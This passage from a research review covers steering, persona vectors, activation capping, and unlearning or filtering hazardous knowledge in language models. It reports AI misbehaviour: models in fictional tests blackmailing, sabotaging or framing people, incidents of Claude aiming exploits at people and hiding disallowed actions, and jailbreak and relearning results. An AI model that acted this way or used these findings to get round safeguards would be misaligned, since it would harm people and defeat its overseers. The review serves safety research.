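A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a readiness to invent facts. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025). They use a written description of the trait to prompt the model to show it in some replies and avoid it in others. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, as with other steering directions. Because the method needs only a description, researchers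 can apply it to almost any trait they can put into words. They can also measure how far a model's activations lie along the vector to see whether fine-tuning has strengthened the trait.

Ordinary inference-time steering subtracts v, the vector for the unwanted trait, whenever the finished model runs. Preventative steering instead adds v, and only during fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way makes the training answers more probable. If a model that invents facts would give those answers a higher probability, training pushes the weights toward inventing facts. When the added vector already supplies that push, the weights need to change less.

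Suppose, in an idealized case, that the training data would move the activations 2 units along the direction for hallucination. If the researcher adds those 2 units by hand, the weights don't need to add any, and the finished model hallucinates no more than it did before. If the researcher adds 3 units, the weights may learn to subtract 1, and the finished model hallucinates less than the original.

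*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* applies the method to a common task, teaching a model new facts. A true fact from after the model's training cutoff looks much like an invented one to the model, because its earlier training gave it no reason to state either. Fine-tuning on such facts can therefore make the model more willing to state things it is unsure of, which would affect its answers on every subject.

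The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 facts from after December 2023, each reworded as 20 questions and answers. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on questions about these facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more afterward. Either kind of steering could bring hallucination back to its original score of about 20 out of 100. At the strengths needed, accuracy on the new facts was 37% with inference-time steering and 79% with preventative steering.

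The model kept about 84% of what it had learned under preventative steering and 36% under inference-time steering. Inference-time steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering did not. Both methods had the same effect on hallucination, so these differences don't arise because one method intervened more weakly. Some of the side effects of acting on a hub therefore come from the method and its timing. Inference-time steering may do worse because it steers the model away from all low-confidence answers, including those based on newly learned facts.

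The researchers also tried preventative steering on correct medical answers and on the model's own answers, where there was nothing to prevent. The model's score for evil stayed at zero and its MMLU score barely changed, but its sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their usual levels to nearly zero, much as with the 3 added units.

That could be an improvement with no downside, or it could mean that the model now agrees less with users who are right, as happened with the steering direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. MMLU wouldn't detect this, and all of these results come from one fairly small model.

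### The Assistant Axis

Preventative steering requires a developer to name the trait in advance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for something more general, a single direction that captures how far a model is playing the helpful Assistant that users normally meet. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, and developers then train it to play this one.

The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, they wrote five sets of instructions and combined them with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. Another model judged which of the 1,200 replies for each character were in character. The average activation over the in-character replies gave a vector for that character.

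The researchers then looked for the main direction along which these vectors differ. In all three models it runs from figures such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the characters line up along it in nearly the same way (correlations above 0.92). The default Assistant lies almost at one end. On the next nine directions, it lies somewhere in the middle. To get the Assistant Axis itself, Lu and colleagues used a simple difference that works even if a model's main direction turns out to be something else:

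v = mean(h, default Assistant) − mean(h, fully role-played characters)

The axis influences many behaviors, as a hub does. When steered away from the Assistant and told to act as a debugger, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering toward the Assistant instead made the models safer. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, in this case by assigning it a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these produced harmful responses 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a jailbreak. Steering cut the rate significantly. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so the axis isn't just another direction for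 refusal.

Models also drift along the axis without being steered. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved away when users talked through emotional problems or pressed the models about their consciousness.

Drift from the Assistant makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant, the more often its second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. A model playing an angel is about as far from the Assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The Assistant Axis measures only distance from a good character, whereas the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o marks one particular kind of bad character.

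### What activation capping does

Lu and colleagues propose activation capping to keep a model from drifting too far. At each chosen layer, and for every word or word fragment, they replace the activation h with

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. The calculation first measures how far the activation lies toward the Assistant, h · v. If that is at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. With a threshold of 10, an activation at 12 stays at 12, while one at 7 moves up by 3 units. Despite the name, the cap works as a floor here.

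To choose τ, the researchers measured the positions of 912,000 replies from the default Assistant and other characters, then tried several percentiles of those positions as the threshold. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability, and is close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. Capping a single layer did little, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network.

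With these settings, harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and some settings improved them slightly. These figures are probably a little too favorable, because the researchers picked the settings that did best on the same tests. The remaining risk is large, since a 60% cut from a rate of 65 to 89% still leaves about 26 to 35% of the responses harmful.

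The researchers then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user who believed they were discovering a new theory of machine consciousness mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user they weren't losing touch with reality. With capping, it hedged and suggested healthier behavior. In another, the uncapped Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognized signs of serious distress.

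Lu and colleagues hadn't tuned the cap on conversations like these, in which nobody was trying to break the safeguards. They did check the chosen setting on such conversations, but they report only a handful. Still, correcting failures that were not on the developer's list is the kind of benefit we would expect if the case for hubs is right.

### Does a threshold make a hub cheaper to act on?

Ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount, even when nothing is wrong, whereas capping changes only those below a threshold. If activations fell below the threshold in only 5% of replies, the other 95% would be unchanged, and a developer could act on a hub with very few side effects.

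The threshold in these experiments was much less selective than that. It was close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies, so about half of those replies fall below it if they are spread evenly around the average. Individual words vary more than whole replies, so the cap probably acts at some point in nearly every reply. But the cap corrects only the shortfall, which will usually be small for a normal reply. Capping's advantage over a constant push is therefore probably that it acts strongly only when the model has drifted.

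Most of the harm should then fall on people who have a good reason to want something other than the Assistant. Requests for a particular authorial voice and emotional disclosures are among the messages that move a model furthest from it. The formula uses only the activation's position along v, so it would treat a convincing villain in a novel and a jailbreak alike if both lay equally far from the Assistant.

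The capability tests are weak evidence on this. Lu and colleagues found that technical questions and well-defined tasks keep a model near the Assistant persona, so a cap would have little to correct on a math test. Those scores would probably have stayed about the same even if capping had made the model's fiction much worse.

The test of emotional intelligence is more informative, and the researchers included it because they suspected that capping might weaken such skills. A better comparison would score capping and constant steering on fiction and role-play, with the steering strengths set to prevent as many harmful responses as capping does. So far, there is good evidence that capping does little harm to performance on routine tasks, but little evidence about how it affects tasks that take a model out of its usual role.

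### Training on reasons instead of cases

Capping restrains a character that training has already produced, but Anthropic has also tried to improve the character itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. In each of a set of fictional tests, the model acts as an agent with a strong goal and can achieve it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in this way 22% of the time on average.

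The obvious remedy was to train on similar cases. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, then trained on only the replies in which it avoided those means. They also tried training on replies that explained the ethical reasons for this choice, using the same kind of scenario. To get these explanations, they added instructions about values when generating the replies and removed the instructions before training.

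In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user asks for advice about a situation in which they could get what they want by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude gives a careful answer in line with its constitution, then rewrites it with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

| Training data | Size in tokens (words or word fragments) | Misaligned behavior on the tests |
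|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar cases, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

On these tests, training on advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data on similar cases. The difference was larger in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior, where training on advice reduced misalignment but training on similar cases didn't. Training on advice also gave the best overall score for misaligned behavior among the models compared.

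This result counts against one of the main arguments for targeting leaf behaviors, that a developer can check whether a narrow change worked. The change worked in the tests, where the models nearly stopped blackmailing people. But blackmail in a test mattered mostly as a sign of a wider problem, and Kutasov and colleagues point out that removing the sign without fixing the problem makes misalignment harder to detect. Targeting a leaf is safer when the leaf is the whole problem. For example, they think direct training is sensible for something like susceptibility to one specific jailbreak.

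It is less clear why advice carried over. Kutasov and colleagues emphasize the reasons, and the table partly supports this, because adding reasons to similar cases cut misalignment from 15% to about 3%. But the audited models seem to have included one trained on the larger set of similar cases, which also had reasons, so reasons may be necessary but not enough. The advice also looked nothing like the test, so the model couldn't improve just by learning to recognize that kind of scenario.

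Quality also mattered, because advice without the final rewriting hardly helped. A developer who only adds ethical conversations to the training data shouldn't expect the same result.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, before any training on conversations. In one experiment, training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither was written to address blackmail. In smaller models, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

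Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Good conduct seems to be tied to a character that the model doesn't always play. If so, training can improve the hub and still fail when the model switches to another character. Capping is meant to prevent that switch.

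### How far the improvements reach

OpenAI has reported a similar success with reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 5% of the training data was realistic scenarios that reward 15 good traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, across 12 fields including medicine and law. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these scenarios.

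The trait data improved results on several alignment benchmarks, but outsiders don't know the details of the scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, therefore built their own scenarios and reproduced the result on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The good traits appeared in fields they had left out of training, scores on alignment benchmarks rose, and the model was more resistant to prompts that told it to play a bad character.

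The effects were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for these models and that newer models have less room to improve. The second explanation would matter for the choice between hubs and leaves, because changing a hub might have smaller benefits but the same side effects.

Training aimed at a single failure can also generalize. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once for each failure, which may explain why their methods did better than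 training on a single type of scenario. Still, reducing deception on a new test only shows that a method generalizes within deception, while a change of character should improve other behaviors too.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

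Lindsey's remark is a judgment in a statement of research priorities, so it can't outweigh an experiment by itself. But Lindsey made it in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and Anthropic had used the methods in that post on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The remark is also compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that training on advice carries over better than training on similar cases, because the better method could still leave large gaps.

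Together, these findings suggest that targeting a hub is harder than advocates of hub interventions assume. Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code can change a model's character unintentionally, yet when a company tries to improve its model's character, the model's behavior often changes in only some of the intended situations. An intervention aimed at a hub may therefore change only leaf behaviors.

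Developers are nonetheless choosing to emphasize values. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, around five values. The most basic is being faithful to what people intend. The others are keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people decide and act for themselves, and taking care over those affected. OpenAI gives much the same reason as Anthropic's constitution, that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It also kept firm safety boundaries, so it still uses specific rules where the stakes are highest.

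This shows what OpenAI prefers, but it isn't evidence that the preference is right, because a document doesn't affect a model until training puts it into effect. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version (凤凰网, *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). Even a comparison of models trained before and after the change might show little difference, since Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

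### Unrelated behaviors and hidden harm

In these studies, training on advice reduced blackmail, and capping helped with delusions as well as jailbreaks. These gains are broad, but nearly all of them are on failures the researchers were already looking for. The studies tested few of the behaviors people want to keep, where the interventions are more likely to do harm.

Preventative steering was tested on MMLU and the newly taught facts, and capping was tested on four benchmarks. *Teaching Claude Why* mostly reports tests of alignment and of knowledge of the constitution, which wouldn't show whether a model had become preachy or reluctant to help. One example in the post gives a slight hint of such a side effect. After training on advice, a model facing a routine, properly authorized shutdown considered five options, including blackmail, before deciding to comply. Complying is far better than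 blackmail, but so much deliberation could be tiresome in everyday work, and longer replies were among the most common side effects in the steering experiments.

Four tests might be enough to detect a wide disturbance. In Ong and colleagues' matrix for Gemma-3-4B, steering one behavior detectably changed about a third of the others. If an intervention on character did the same, testing four behaviors picked at random would reveal at least one change about four times in five.

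Researchers most often use tests of knowledge and mathematics to show that an intervention is harmless. These tests are among the least likely to reveal harm, because reasoning was among the abilities that steering disturbed least in Siu and colleagues' experiments.

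## Unlearning experiments on isolated and foundational knowledge

Developers face the same choice between hubs and leaves when they want to remove knowledge from a model, such as one person's private details or information about biological weapons. A leaf is a fact or skill that little else depends on, such as somebody's birthplace. A hub is knowledge that much else depends on, such as how viruses enter cells. Deleting that hub should remove many dangerous details at once, but also a good deal of ordinary medicine. Deleting the dangerous details one by one should spare the medicine, but it works only if the model can't infer them again from what is left.

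Links between facts are sometimes easier to study than links between behaviors, because logic determines which facts follow from which others, whereas nobody can say in advance how much initiative should affect empathy. Researchers can therefore list what deleting a fact should affect and compare that list with what the model lost.

### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods train the finished model a little further to minimize a loss with two parts:

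total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the retain loss is low when it still does well on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

The simplest forget loss is log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to a text y in the forget set. Minimizing it makes the text less probable, which is the reverse of ordinary training, so researchers call the method gradient ascent. The logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so training can go on damaging the model long after the fact is gone. Negative preference optimization avoids this by comparing π(y) with the original model's probability, π₀(y):

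forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (π(y)/π₀(y))^β)

This loss can't fall below zero. With the constant β set to 1, the pressure to lower the text's probability starts out as strong as in gradient ascent, but drops to 18% of that once the text is a tenth as probable as before.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead. It trains the model so that its activations are close to a random vector on text from the forget set and nearly unchanged on text from the retain set. In the other methods, the retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a KL penalty like the one Kaczér and colleagues used.

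The two losses conflict wherever the forget set and the rest of the model's knowledge share concepts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened the model's recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. The forget loss only requires "Paris" to become less probable, which can happen if the model loses the link between France and Paris, the meaning of "capital," or even the expectation that an answer follows "is." The forget loss doesn't distinguish between these changes, so a method aimed at a leaf can damage a hub.

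### Facts that a model can infer again

Even a clean deletion may not last if other facts imply the missing one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a deletion superficial if the target still follows from what the model knows, and deep if it doesn't. One of their examples is a family of three, in which Camila Flores and Xavier Ross are married and Wyatt Ross is their son. A model might store this as six facts:

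| Tie | Facts |
|---|---|
| Camila and Wyatt | Camila's child is Wyatt; Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| Camila and Xavier | Camila's husband is Xavier; Xavier's wife is Camila |
| Xavier and Wyatt | Xavier's child is Wyatt; Wyatt's father is Xavier |

Suppose a developer wants to delete the fact "Camila's child is Wyatt." Deleting only that sentence fails because it still follows from "Wyatt's mother is Camila." Deleting both facts in the first row also fails, because Camila's husband, Xavier, is Wyatt's father, and under the paper's rules a husband's child is also his wife's child. The developer must also delete either both facts about the marriage or both facts about Wyatt's father. That is four of the six facts, and two of those four concern Xavier, whom the target fact doesn't mention.

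Adding a sister for Wyatt, Nora, doubles the number of facts to twelve. The target can now also be inferred from two of the new facts, that Camila is Nora's mother and that Nora is Wyatt's sister. Deleting what looked like a single leaf therefore requires removing at least six facts, which must cut either Wyatt or Camila off from the rest of the family. Removing the marriage and the sibling tie isn't enough, because the model could infer that Wyatt and Nora are siblings from their shared father, and then infer the target.

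To score a method, Wu and colleagues look at the sets of facts that would be just enough to delete, and choose the one that the method came closest to removing. Call this set M, and let D be all the facts that the method removed. Then

recall = (number of facts in both D and M) / (number of facts in M)

accuracy = (number of facts outside M that survive) / (number of facts outside M)

A perfect deletion scores 1 on both recall and accuracy. A method that removed the six facts around Wyatt and one of the other six would have a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.83.

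The researchers taught four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters about 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules of inference. They then tried four unlearning methods on 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Preventing a model from inferring a single target from other facts could require more than ten deletions. Gradient ascent removed the target itself with little other loss, but no method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any model. Among results with a recall of at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, so deleting one fact also removed nearly a quarter of everything else the model had learned about these people. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. After gradient ascent, the two larger models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the other family relationships.

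The threshold of 0.8 is also lenient. M is minimal, so leaving even one of its facts in place allows the target to be inferred again, unless the method happens to have broken the inference elsewhere. In the example with Nora, a method that removed five of the six facts would score 0.83 and still fail. However, none of the four methods used a retain set, which would probably have reduced the damage, and the larger models did somewhat better than the smaller ones. The study is good evidence that deep deletion does much more damage than superficial deletion, but its exact figures probably won't hold for current models.

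Later work found the same weakness outside invented families. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes how someone can reconstruct a deleted fact by asking indirect questions about related facts the model retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) responds by searching backward from the target for the premises that support it, then removing selected ones.

Knowledge editing replaces a fact instead of deleting it, and the editor wants the consequences of the new fact to follow. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "ripple effect" to 2023 work by Cohen and colleagues on such edits. For example, if an edit makes a model accept that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also accept that Lily-Rose Depp is Jack's sibling. A developer who wants to delete a consequence must instead remove premises that imply it, which means intervening upstream even when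 the goal is narrow. Removing any one of several sets of premises is usually enough, and the best set to delete is the one whose loss matters least, not necessarily the smallest.

### Damage to neighboring knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is closely related to knowledge that people want models to keep. The standard test for removing it uses WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A method does well if it lowers accuracy on those questions while accuracy stays high on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Most of MMLU is unrelated to biology, so it is a poor measure of whether a model that has unlearned anthrax still knows about vaccines.

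Rinberg and colleagues measure that damage by distance. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and generated about 353,000 questions. For influenza B, the closest articles cover other flu viruses, those at ranks 50 to 100 include one on rhinoviruses, and those at ranks 250 to 500 include one on herd immunity. The ripple effect at distance x is

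R(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over all topics at distance x

The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, and accuracy generally recovered with distance. Two methods caused steep losses even on distant topics, while two others left distant topics almost untouched. When the researchers tested methods on models from other families, each method's curve of accuracy against distance was nearly identical across models. In the ablation and steering experiments, by contrast, the hubs changed from model to model. A developer can probably learn a good deal about an unlearning method's side effects from tests on someone else's model, although the comparison across families covered only two of the eight methods.

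Unexpectedly, accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the most closely related topics, a difference Rinberg and colleagues call the "bomb-next-door" gap. The methods seem to have suppressed particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. Part of the gap may arise because questions generated from Wikipedia are easier than ones written by experts. If the gap is real, these methods have some of the drawbacks of both kinds of target. They damage harmless knowledge, as an intervention on a hub would, and leave closely related hazards in place, as an intervention on a leaf would.

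Multiple-choice questions may understate the losses, because a model can pick the right option without being able to explain it. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used open-ended questions instead in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They took keywords from the forget set, generated harmless questions about them, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or gibberish, and no answer to these questions scored 1 before unlearning.

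| Method | Material removed | Neighboring questions scoring 1 after unlearning | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random answers | Harmful advice | 38.5% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | Harmful advice | 75.2% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| Negative preference optimization | Harmful advice | 31.7% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | Hazardous biology | 45.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

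After biology unlearning, the model got the lowest score on nearly half of the questions about neighboring topics, while its MMLU score fell by about one point. The neighboring-topic test had only 105 questions, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The model could no longer give a coherent answer to a question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

Ko and colleagues also trained another model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned models would fail. Answers to between 82% and 99% of the questions in the resulting sets got the lowest score. The researchers selected questions that an unlearned model had failed, so these figures show that such failures are easy to find but don't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

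Adding the lost knowledge back didn't solve the problem. When the researchers retrained one unlearned model on the questions it had failed, its answers to neighboring questions recovered, but 10% or 90% of its responses on the forget set became harmful again, depending on the loss they used. They also repeated the unlearning with the failed questions in the retain set. Over three rounds, the share of neighboring questions with the lowest score went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2% and 27.6%. The search kept finding new failures because a retain set mainly protects the knowledge it covers.

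The pattern extends to security knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) introduces safe questions close to WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, and notes that unlearning methods often do badly on adjacent concepts even when they do well on general tests. In *SoSBench* (2025), unlearning hazardous science made two models only slightly safer, mainly because they had become worse at biology, and the safety benefit didn't transfer.

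### Unlearning a refusal

Developers can also apply unlearning to a behavior. A medical or security company may want a model that refuses less in its own field but stays just as cautious elsewhere. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether this is possible. In one Mistral and one Qwen model, they removed refusals in either cybersecurity or a category called safety, then measured refusals in seven domains. The table shows the percentage of test prompts that the Mistral model refused.

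| Domain tested | Original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
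| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had one large side effect, a 30-point drop in safety refusals. Removing safety refusals affected almost every domain, and lowered refusals in cybersecurity and bias by 57 points each, about as much as in safety itself. Averaged over the six domains not targeted, refusals fell by 6 points when cybersecurity was the target and 29 when safety was. The Qwen model showed a similar contrast, with averages of 4 and 32 points. The two interventions reduced refusals in their own domains by similar amounts, 61 points for cybersecurity and 57 for safety, so the broader effect of removing safety refusals isn't due to a much stronger intervention.

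Safety therefore looks like a hub among refusals, while cybersecurity looks closer to a leaf. The labels may explain part of this difference, because the safety prompts came from several general collections of harmful requests and the category could be broader than the others.

Mushtaq and colleagues attribute the spread to overlap between concepts in the original model. They computed a direction for each of the two concepts at an early layer, where the computation that determines refusal may begin, and compared each direction with the activations for prompts from other domains. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with every domain. This matches the pattern of side effects, but two interventions are too few to establish the explanation. Similarity between directions also predicted side effects poorly in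 most of the ablation and steering experiments.

The last column of the table shows an attempt to limit the damage by adding refusals from the affected domains, and some harmless examples, to the training data. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, but the bias refusal rate regained only 17 of the 57 points it had lost. In Qwen, cybersecurity refusals rose from 13% to 55%, well short of the original 93%. Safety refusals stayed low in both models, so a developer can make the change partly selective if they know which other domains to protect.

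Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but it is milder than the broad malice that can follow fine-tuning on harmful data. They measured only whether models refused, and Betley and colleagues found that a model can stop refusing without becoming broadly misaligned. The spread is still a warning for anyone who relaxes a single safeguard, especially since unlearning lowered MMLU scores by at most about one point.

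### Filtering the training data

Deleted knowledge often returns after further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing unlearning safeguards. The new data needn't concern the deleted subject. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* offers a plausible reason. If unlearning mostly disrupts shared biological concepts and leaves the hazardous facts that depend on them intact, then harmless biology text can repair those concepts and make the facts available again.

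A developer can intervene further upstream by removing the relevant text before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. In the full version of their filter, a keyword list flags documents that might contain hazardous biology, and a small classifier decides which to remove. The strictest version used only keywords and removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge.

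Filtering was also harder to reverse than RMU in other comparisons, but the size of its advantage varied. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it took 50 steps after RMU and 325 to 350 after filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest model (1.8 billion parameters), relearning took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU. It took 13 times as many when they filtered out individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Filtering at this level also did less damage to biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

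Filtering became more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford express this as a slowdown, which is how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. For their largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and about 7,000 with the finer method.

Filtering with the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the training compute, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The larger drawback is that a developer has to train the model from scratch, and must do so again if the filter removed the wrong material. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, its precision was only 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

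Filtering training data also damages neighboring knowledge, as unlearning does. When Shilov and colleagues removed only biology articles, their model became somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A stricter filter that also removed those subjects made biology only slightly harder to relearn and did much more damage to the model's knowledge of them. They propose training the model so that learning biology mostly changes a small reserved part of the weights, which the developer then deletes. This resisted relearning as well as strict filtering did and preserved more of the neighboring subjects, but it used about 5% more compute. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made of many specialized parts called experts. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, removing the experts that held hazardous knowledge still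 worked better than the unlearning methods it was compared with.

Models can still recover the missing knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search for the information. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that relatively little further training could reverse filtering in models trained on protein sequences instead of human language.

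*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some of a filtered model's weights, without changing its output, made it relearn faster. Its accuracy after 293 training updates rose from 58.5% to 69.3%, about the same as for the unfiltered model. Slow relearning therefore depends partly on how the weights are arranged, as well as on what was left out of the training data. Developers may be able to exploit this to slow relearning further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) both filtered out medical knowledge and actively suppressed it during pretraining. Their model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model that had only been filtered did.

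Filtering probably suits knowledge better than behavior. Earlier studies cited by Rathi and Radford found that models trained on less toxic text can be harder to teach how to handle toxic requests. In medicine, by contrast, the model with the finer filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model after the same refusal training, without refusing more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because the filtered model only had to tell familiar from unfamiliar material. Filtered models were also worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who filters out a whole field may find it hard to set different rules for its parts later.

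## Methods for keeping an intervention narrow

The choice between hubs and leaves would matter much less if developers could change any behavior without affecting the others. Several steering methods are designed to do this, and most reduce some side effects. How successful they look depends heavily on which side effects researchers test for.

### General abilities, related behaviors and unusual inputs

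An intervention is specific if it changes only the intended behavior. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps behaviors closely related to the target. Robust specificity means that it keeps those related behaviors even when the inputs differ from the ones used to design the intervention, as they do in an attack. The measure for each part is a simple difference:

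Δ = m(steered model) − m(original model)

Here m is a score for which higher is better, so a negative Δ indicates damage.

Goyal and Daumé's test case is overrefusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it resembles a harmful one. Steering should make the model answer such requests while preserving a related behavior, the refusal of harmful ones. To test robust specificity, they put each of 25 jailbreaks in front of 100 harmful requests. They tried five steering methods on four models. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for partial orthogonalization, a method designed to protect justified refusals.

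| Model | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9 | −1 | −3 | −25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +7 | −2 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +28 | +2 | +1 | −9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +9 | 0 | +4 | −10 |

The steered models were much easier to jailbreak, though a developer who looked only at the first three columns would consider the intervention a success. The other four methods had the same problem in every model, with losses of 5 to 30 points.

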